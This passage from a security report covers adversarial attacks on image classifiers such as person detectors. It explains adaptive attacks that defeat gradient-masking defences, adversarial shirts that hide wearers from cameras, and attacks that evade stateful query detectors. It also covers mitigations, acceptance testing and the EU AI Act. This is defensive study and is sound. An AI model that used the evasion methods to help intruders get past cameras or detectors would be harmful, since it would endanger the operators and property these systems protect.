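L is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and altered pictures, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E does not. The researchers converted the losses to accuracies and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

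The researchers then examined the 2,629 altered test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three team members and the AI model GPT-4 tried to label them. Even if people labelled all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be only about 90%. Based on this labelling, the researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced something that looked like a different object. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

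The human test was small, and the participants worked on the project. It still suggests that a budget of 8/255 is too large for 32-by-32-pixel pictures, because an attacker can sometimes change what the picture shows. Vendors shouldn't promise 100% at that budget, nor should customers ask for it.

The scaling results are more useful for choosing an efficient model. With the same training budget, one of the team's networks with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, slightly better than an earlier record holder with 267 million. A network half the size of the most efficient one is predicted to need only about 10% more training compute, which could be a good trade for a camera with a small chip.

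### What a benchmark score leaves out

A robust accuracy figure applies only to one limit on the size of an attacker's changes (the budget) and one way of measuring that size. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier did well up to the budget used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note that training only on L∞ changes gives limited protection against changes that are small by another measure, such as the number of altered pixels.

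*Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated test that attacks ten RobustBench models under L∞, L2 and L1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacks RobustBench models by changing a limited number of pixels. Its new attack broke 455 CIFAR-10 cases that an established combination of attacks missed, but missed 263 that the combination broke. A tester who ran only one would overestimate the models' robustness, so it is safer to count a picture as broken if any attack breaks it.

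These scores are less useful to camera maker B, because a shirt can change thousands of pixels by almost any amount. A detector with 75% robust accuracy at 8/255 might resist printed shirts better than an ordinary one, or no better at all. In principle, B can replace the pixel budget in the training objective with a set of printed patterns on moving cloth, under different lights and at different distances. The training loop stays the same, but each attack has to simulate the shirt, so the detector's resistance to real shirts depends on how accurate the simulation is.

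### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing replaces a test with a proof. The product makes many copies of each picture, adds random noise to every colour value, labels each copy and returns the most common label. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, no change with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

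can alter the final answer. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into the corresponding z. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58.

The proof works because the noisy copies of a picture overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered one. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the winning label's share can fall from p to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), wherever the network's decision boundaries lie. A change of 0.5 leaves the label a share of at least Φ(0.33), or 63%, so it still wins. At 0.58 the lower limit reaches 50% and the guarantee ends. Below that distance, the guarantee holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented.

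The certificate takes a lot of computation because the vendor can't test all possible noise and has to estimate p from a sample. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, the vendor needs 688 noisy copies that all get the same label, so a camera would have to run its network 688 times on one frame.

The certified distance is also small. A change of 0.58 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture alters each colour value by 2.7 brightness steps, and over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by less than half a step. The certificate does not cover turning one black pixel white, which has an L2 size of 1.73, or many of the changes that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), certified distances are typically smaller than changes that people cannot see. More noise gives a larger R if p stays the same, but it also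 hides the details that the network needs, so p tends to fall.

A certificate means that the label won't change, not that it is right. If the camera has already mistaken a person for a coat rack, smoothing can certify the mistake. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions an attack on certified defences, the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues. Such an attack can't disprove the theorem, but it can succeed outside the theorem's conditions, for example with a change that exceeds R and still looks harmless to a person. A printed shirt also changes the image in ways that are far outside those conditions.

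### Defences that only appeared to work

Vendors who find adversarial training too costly may prefer to clean up the input or add a component that makes attacks fail. CERT/CC's 2020 advisory warned against this, and strong evidence supports the warning. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The researchers defeated six of those completely and one partly. A model trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

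Rounding can hide the gradient, as it did in defensive distillation. Suppose a product rounds each brightness value to one of eight levels before classification, which makes most slopes zero. Athalye and colleagues run the complete product to get its output, but compute the slopes as though the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. The slopes are slightly wrong, but rounding changes the picture so little that they are still useful, and the attack takes more steps to make up for the errors. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of an image clean-up defence by Chuan Guo and colleagues to 0% on ImageNet.

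Random cropping or noise changes the gradient each time the model runs, so the attacker computes it for many random draws and follows the average. Smoothing also uses noise, but its guarantee is proven and holds even if the attacker finds a gradient.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack has failed because of a bad gradient and not because the model is robust:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
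- An attacker who can only send queries does better than one with full access.
- Some pictures keep their correct labels even with an unlimited budget.
- Random guessing finds altered inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

These checks take little effort and catch problems. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on ballots, one attack could change every pixel by any amount. It should have reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% but left it at 16%. The attack had failed, so the researchers worked on a better version of a related attack instead. *Auto-ART* runs checks of this kind before its main attacks, including a comparison between full access and query access.

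A defence that passes such checks may still be vulnerable. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and, using existing tools, reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. The defences' designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it, or had chosen a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success.

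One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient at nearby points. On RobustBench, a model with this defence has a robust accuracy of 18.5%. Several other published defences score below 2%.

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked combinations of a new defence with adversarial training. Many were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training had failed to find strong enough adversarial examples. A vendor who adds a second defence to a robust model should therefore compare the combination's robustness with the original model's.

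The researchers conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each has to fit its defence. The maintainers of the RobustBench leaderboard agree that such attacks can't be standardised, so they accept only certain kinds of defence and test those with AutoAttack. In the *RobustBench* paper, they also invite adaptive attacks from outsiders, especially when AutoAttack's results suggest that a score is too high. The current leaders deserve that scrutiny because the technique in *MeanSparse* flattens small variations inside the network, which can remove the slope that gradient-based attacks follow.

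In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a method that combines a network's internal signals from noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions. Standard adaptive techniques cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. The researchers had to correct their results because a bug in an earlier version of their attack produced changes ten times larger than the budget allowed, so anyone who tests a repair should measure the change in the finished picture rather than trust the setting in the attack software.

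### An acceptance test for a retrained model

B should decide what counts as a pass before anyone runs the tests, because afterwards it will be tempting to accept whatever the new model achieves. B should also keep the old model to test both on the same inputs. Someone who didn't design the repair should run the attacks, since the designers of all thirteen defences had missed ways around their own work.

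B repeats the finder's test from the original report with the same shirt, camera, distance and lighting, along with the plain-shirt control. It then varies the conditions slightly, because a fix that works only at the reported angle is of little use.

In an **adaptive attack**, the attacker gets the new model's parameters and a full description of the repair, then designs a new shirt to defeat it. The attack has to cover the complete product, including any step that cleans up the picture. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest gradient attack and adding complexity only when it fails. If the result shows any of the warning signs above, the tester has to improve the attack before drawing a conclusion.

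AutoAttack, a standard attack suite, works on digital pictures, so B can learn little from it about shirts. But it is quick to run, lets B compare the new model with published ones, and may expose a weakness that an attacker could use elsewhere, such as on uploaded video. B should report the measure and the budget with the score.

To measure **clean accuracy**, both models label the same large set of ordinary pictures that neither saw in training. The pictures should come from B's own cameras, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure how well a model works in a dark stockroom.

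B lists the pictures that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. These are sometimes called negative flips. Average accuracy can hide them because new successes offset new mistakes.

Suppose B's results are as follows, with the digital tests treating "person" and "no person" as two labels:

| Test | Pass mark | Old model | New model | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported shirt | At most 1 miss in 30 walks | 18 misses | 0 misses | Yes |
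| New shirt designed against the model under test | At most 3 misses in 30 walks | 18 misses | 9 misses | No |
| AutoAttack, L∞ 8/255 | At least 50% robust accuracy | 0% | 52% | Yes |
| 10,000 ordinary pictures | Loss of at most 2 points | 96% | 95% | Yes |
| Changed answers | No important group gets worse | – | 350 new mistakes, 250 old ones corrected | No |

The new model had no misses in 30 independent walks with the reported shirt, but the 95% interval for its true miss rate still runs from 0% to about 11%. For the new shirt, which had 9 misses, the interval is 17% to 48%. The new model is probably harder to fool than the old one, but an intruder with a fresh design would still have a reasonable chance of evading detection.

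B can check whether the drop in clean accuracy is real with McNemar's test, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses to compare attacks. The test counts only the 600 pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models were equally accurate, about 300 of these would be new mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 12. The actual number is 350, about four standard deviations higher, so chance is a poor explanation.

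A loss of one point may be acceptable, but B should look at the 350 pictures before deciding. If 120 of them show people crouching, a burglar can evade the new detector by crouching, without a printed shirt, and B shouldn't release it. B could add more pictures of crouching people and retrain, but it would have to repeat every test, because retraining changes the parameters that produced the earlier results.

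The same comparison should cover altered pictures, since a model can lose robustness while its clean accuracy holds steady. This update can't lower robust accuracy, which was 0% in the old model, but later updates can. Robust overfitting and the failed combinations with adversarial training both show that further work on a robust model can undo part of the gain. B should keep every altered picture and printed pattern that fooled an earlier version and test each new version on all of them. It also needs a fresh adaptive attack each time, because the saved inputs were designed to fool earlier models.

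If crouching people are no longer a problem but new shirts still hide their wearers in about 9 of 30 walks, B could reasonably release the model as an improvement. But B has not met its own target for the adaptive attack, so it shouldn't call the flaw fixed in the release notes. They could read: "This version detects people wearing the reported pattern. In our tests, a new pattern designed against this version still hid its wearer in 9 of 30 walks, down from 18. Keep the second sensor switched on."

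## Protecting a system whose classifier remains vulnerable

Camera maker B's retrained detector still misses a person in a newly designed shirt in 9 of 30 walks. Suppose a warehouse operator uses B's cameras. The operator can't retrain the detector, and removing the cameras would make the building less safe. But the operator can reduce the danger without changing the model, because it decides who may enter, which other sensors to install and what happens when a camera reports an empty room.

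### Finding the systems that contain the model

Vulnerability scanners look up the version numbers that products report, and Spring and colleagues doubt that this can find learned components. A camera may report its software version, but the model is a file of numbers inside it, so the scanner has nothing to match unless B has listed that software version as affected. Spring and colleagues expect staff to do most of this work by hand in the medium term, adding notes to the organisation's inventory.

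A software bill of materials (SBOM) can save some of that work. It lists the components in a product, usually with each one's supplier, version and dependencies. If B's list includes libpng, the warehouse can check whether its cameras have the faulty version. The same list may include the program that runs the detector but omit the detector itself. An AI bill of materials adds details of the learned parts, such as the model's name, version, publisher and training data, and any earlier model it came from. Its usefulness depends on what the vendor chooses to enter. Spring and colleagues think vendors will find it harder to keep their choice of model secret where the law gives people a strong right to an explanation of automated decisions.

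Fine-tuned copies are the hardest to trace. Fine-tuning means taking a published model and training it further on one's own data, as B did with the public person detector. A digital fingerprint identifies one exact file, so it changes if a single parameter changes or if the file is converted to another format. Searching by name can find too many models. A search for "Faster R-CNN" finds the designers' original MATLAB release, their later Python release, and the versions other developers have since built for several machine-learning libraries, whether or not they share parameters. An inventory therefore needs a separate entry for the parent model.

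Knowing which model a copy came from isn't enough to tell whether the copy is vulnerable. Many of the changes that fooled Magika failed against a separately trained copy. A fine-tuned copy starts from the original's parameters, so it probably shares more of its errors, but finding out how many requires testing it.

After questioning its suppliers, the warehouse might end up with this inventory:

| System | Model | Who can influence the input | What the label triggers |
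|---|---|---|---|
| Stockroom cameras | B's detector, fine-tuned from a public one | Anyone in the room | The burglar alarm |
| Visitor door | Undisclosed face recogniser | Anyone at the door | The door unlocks |
| Parcel sorter | Public image classifier | Warehouse staff | A parcel moves to another belt |

The last two columns matter more than the model's name. The warehouse should look at the visitor door early, even though the supplier won't identify the model, because a stranger can stand in front of the door and a wrong label would let them in.

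### Where an operator can intervene

Spring and colleagues describe a deployed model as one part of a larger system. A sensor collects data from the surroundings, software prepares the data for the model, and other software acts on the model's output. Monitoring tools track the system as it runs. An attacker can exploit any of these parts, and an operator can add protection at any of them.

| Place | Measure in the warehouse | Attack it stops | Attack it doesn't stop |
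|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Staff must wear plain uniforms, and a guard checks | A printed shirt during working hours | The same shirt at night, when the guard has gone home |
| Sensor | A motion sensor or infrared camera | A pattern that exists only in visible colours | An intruder who has prepared for both sensors |
| Before the model | The alarm accepts video only from the warehouse's own cameras | Someone who substitutes an altered recording | A shirt, which the genuine camera films faithfully |
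| Monitoring | Software looks for suspicious series of inputs | Many attacks that need repeated attempts | An input that the attacker finished elsewhere |
| After the model | "No person" can never switch off another protection | One wrong label that disables the whole alarm | A theft that only the camera could have noticed |

Filtering inputs before they reach the model works best when the filter checks something definite, such as which device sent the video. Cleaning up the picture usually fails against an attacker who knows about the cleanup.

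Restricting access to the classifier can also help. Administrators commonly keep SMB, the Windows file-sharing service, off the internet because it has had many flaws, and the warehouse can likewise keep its parcel sorter on an internal network. This doesn't work for a malware scanner, which has to read files that attackers have written.

### Adding a second sensor

Spring and colleagues' suggestion of infrared cameras is reasonable, but they did not test it.

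The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the alarm combines the two. Suppose a motion sensor misses 5% of intruders and the shirt defeats the camera 30% of the time. If either device can trigger the alarm and their failures are independent, the alarm misses an intruder wearing the shirt 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of the time. Even if the failures are related, the alarm can't miss more than 5% of these intruders, because the motion sensor has to fail too.

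Some installers set the alarm to sound only when both devices are triggered, which reduces false alarms. But an intruder then has to defeat only one of them, and the chance of a miss rises to 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 33.5%, worse than the camera alone. Letting either device raise the alarm can increase false alarms. If the camera causes two a month and the motion sensor three, the staff may have to deal with five, and they may start to ignore them.

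The 5% figure also comes from intruders who weren't trying to defeat the motion sensor. A fair test needs someone who knows about the two devices and tries to get past both at once.

Adding a second camera from B would help less. Xu and colleagues' shirt was much less effective at an angle of 30 degrees, so a camera on another wall might detect the wearer. But Hu and colleagues designed their clothing to work from more angles, and two cameras with the same detector tend to make the same mistakes.

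### Limiting the number of queries

Company C sells video monitoring as an online service. Suppose it lets each customer submit 100 pictures a day and returns a label for each. An attack that needs 10,000 queries then takes 100 days. The same limit has very different effects on the attacks described earlier:

| Attack | Queries to the real classifier | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| The 10,000-query attack | 10,000 | 100 days |
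| GuidedRay on CIFAR-10, 81.0% success | 5,000 | 50 days |
| GuidedRay on CIFAR-10, 14.4% success | 500 | 5 days |
| Winning entry in the 2021 phishing contest | 320 | 4 days |
| Labelling 100 files to train a substitute model | 100 | 1 day |
| Input computed on a public model | None, or one to check it | The same day |

These attacks had different targets, so the table compares delays, not the attacks' overall strength. GuidedRay's 2026 results are the best recent evidence that a limit can help, because cutting the allowance from 5,000 queries to 500 prevented most of its successes. But in that laboratory test, the attacker had one account and stopped at the limit. With 50 accounts, an attacker could send the 10,000 queries in two days. C should therefore apply the limit to each paying customer, or to whatever else is hard to duplicate.

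A limit does nothing against an attack that transfers from a substitute model, because the attacker searches for it on their own computer. It also doesn't protect B's cameras, since anyone can buy one and test patterns at home as often as they like.

The delay helps only if C uses it. If C replaces its model every 60 days, someone who needs 100 days has to redo at least part of the work. C could also look into customers who use their full allowance every day. C has to set the limit with honest customers in mind, because one with 40 cameras may need far more than 100 labels.

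Operators can make each query less informative by returning only a label instead of the classifier's scores. Attackers could copy Proofpoint's mail filter partly because the product revealed its scores. Label-only attacks still work, but they generally need more queries, so hiding the scores and limiting the queries reinforce each other.

### Detecting an attack in progress

An attacker searching for an altered picture that fools the classifier usually sends many nearly identical ones. Some defences therefore compare each query with earlier ones and raise an alert when too many are alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out the difficulty that honest customers may send similar pictures too. For example, stills from a security camera can show the same empty corridor for hours.

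Another method looks for accounts that send many borderline inputs, for which the two most likely labels have almost equal probabilities. Attackers send many of these when they search for the point where the label flips. The same paper notes that an attacker who has got this close to that point is probably close to success, so the alert may come late. The method is also unlikely to catch an image made on a substitute model, particularly if the real classifier mislabels it with high confidence.

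Recent results suggest that these detectors catch the attacks they were built for but miss new ones. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested Blacklight, a well-known similarity detector. Blacklight detected every run of most rival attacks and 95% of runs of another, but no runs of the paper's own attack, which the researchers had adapted to the detector. The researchers had an interest in showing that their attack was better, but the result fits a long history of defences failing against adaptive attacks. C shouldn't treat a month without alerts as evidence that nobody is attacking.

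NVIDIA wants applications to monitor queries, but these results suggest that monitoring alone won't protect them.

False alerts also limit detection. If C has 10,000 honest customers and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, C's staff have to examine 100 innocent accounts to find one or two attackers. Automatically blocking flagged accounts would cut off those 100 customers. Slowing the accounts down until someone reviews them does less damage.

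Attackers can also target the tools used to monitor a model. Operators often check a model's accuracy against a fixed set of benchmark data. Spring and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers with those data so that the model appears to be getting worse, which makes the operator waste money on retraining. The benchmark therefore needs the same protection as the model.

### Limiting what a label can do

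None of these measures guarantees a correct label, so the warehouse should also limit the harm a wrong label can cause. Spring and colleagues recommend the ordinary security principle of least privilege, which means giving each component only the powers it needs.

The face recogniser at the visitor door could unlock the lobby, while the stockroom would also require a card. Someone wearing patterned glasses to impersonate a member of staff would then get only as far as the lobby. A thief who had stolen a card and could also fool the camera could still enter the stockroom.

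A person can confirm decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse. This works against an occasional forced error if the reviewer sees the original input and not just the label, but it works poorly against an attacker who triggers hundreds of false alerts until the reviewer approves everything without looking.

### Closing a case, keeping it open or accepting the risk

An organisation will miss any repair deadline it sets for a classifier that has no complete fix, and marking the case "fixed" to meet the deadline would hide the remaining danger. The three systems in the warehouse need different decisions.

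Spring and colleagues count retiring a vulnerable system as a fix. If the warehouse removes the face recogniser and uses cards alone, the building no longer has the flaw. Adding a card check while keeping the recogniser would be a mitigation.

The case for the stockroom cameras should stay open because a new shirt can still defeat the detector, even though the warehouse has installed the motion sensor and B's update. The case can be marked "mitigated, no fix available", with a named owner and a date for the next review. It closes if B's detector passes its test against new shirts or the warehouse stops relying on the cameras.

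The parcel sorter's vulnerability is a risk worth accepting, because only staff can reach the sorter and a mislabelled parcel wastes a few minutes. Someone with authority over the budget should sign the decision, since the technician who found the flaw may not be entitled to accept losses for the company.

A rough calculation makes such decisions easier to defend. Suppose the warehouse expects a burglary attempt every two years, one burglar in ten would wear a suitable pattern, and an undetected burglary costs €40,000. Without the motion sensor, the shirt adds an expected yearly loss of

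0.5 × 0.1 × 0.30 × €40,000 = €600.

With the sensor and a combined miss rate of 1.5%, this falls to €30. A €1,000 sensor pays for itself in about two years, but one that costs €3,000 a year to run never does.

The least certain figure is the estimate that one burglar in ten would wear a working pattern. If such a pattern went on sale online and half of all burglars wore it, the loss without the sensor would rise to €3,000 a year. The record of an accepted risk should therefore list the events that require a new review, such as the sale of a working pattern, a change of model or a new use for the system. If the parcel sorter were later used to screen parcels for weapons, the old decision would no longer be valid.

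### What the advisory should tell users

CERT/CC's 2020 note says plainly that there is no fix and which defences fail. But it doesn't explain which attacks remain possible after a reader follows its advice, and it gives no date for a review.

An operator needs to know how to recognise an affected product, what an attacker has to do, which protections to add and what they leave open. B could write:

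"This flaw has been mitigated but not fixed. Camera software before version 5.0 often misses people who wear the reported pattern. Version 5.0 detects them, but a new pattern still hid its wearer in 9 of 30 walks. An attacker needs no access to your network and can prepare a pattern using any camera of this model. We recommend installing version 5.0 and connecting a motion sensor, with either device able to raise the alarm. We advise against relying on a second camera of the same model. We will review this notice by 1 March 2027, or earlier if someone publishes a pattern that works on version 5.0."

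B should leave the notice up after the review date and add the new date, even if nothing has changed. Customers who buy an old camera second-hand will need it too.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will legally require some of these protections. Article 15 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines by their use. Two paragraphs of the article, available on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, are most relevant here.

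Paragraph 4 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who deliberately exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including adversarial examples.

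*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also distinguishes changes in a model's output caused by an adversary from those with natural causes, such as inputs unlike the training data. A motion sensor can help with both, since it still works when the camera system misses someone because of a shirt designed to fool it or a dirty lens.

Article 15 requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so a system whose classifier can still be fooled can comply. A maker must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the paragraph on this duty doesn't mention accuracy under attack. B could meet the duty by declaring the 95% that its detector scored on ordinary pictures, and a customer would have to ask for the result under attack, which was 9 misses in 30 walks.

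None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new dates are:

| Date | Systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as identifying people remotely from their faces |
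| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This could discourage makers from redesigning old systems to resist attacks, because a redesign might bring those systems under the Act.

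The warehouse's alarm may never be covered. It detects people without identifying them, so it isn't remote biometric identification. To qualify through Annex I as part of a product, it would have to be a safety component, and the product would have to need an independent assessment before sale. The Omnibus defines safety components broadly enough to include those that protect property, but many alarms may not meet the second condition.

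A high-risk product that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. A European standard, prEN 18282, should provide more detailed guidance. Its scope, as described in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, includes adversarial examples in almost the same words as Article 15. The standard was still a draft in the summer of 2026, when DIN, the German standards body, invited comments until 15 July on its page *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

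The Omnibus may also make inventories easier to compile. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker what information and technical access it will provide. When someone else turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. The written-agreement requirement doesn't cover components, other than general-purpose AI models, that anyone can download under a free and open-source licence, so a maker that builds on a free person detector will still have to test it for itself.
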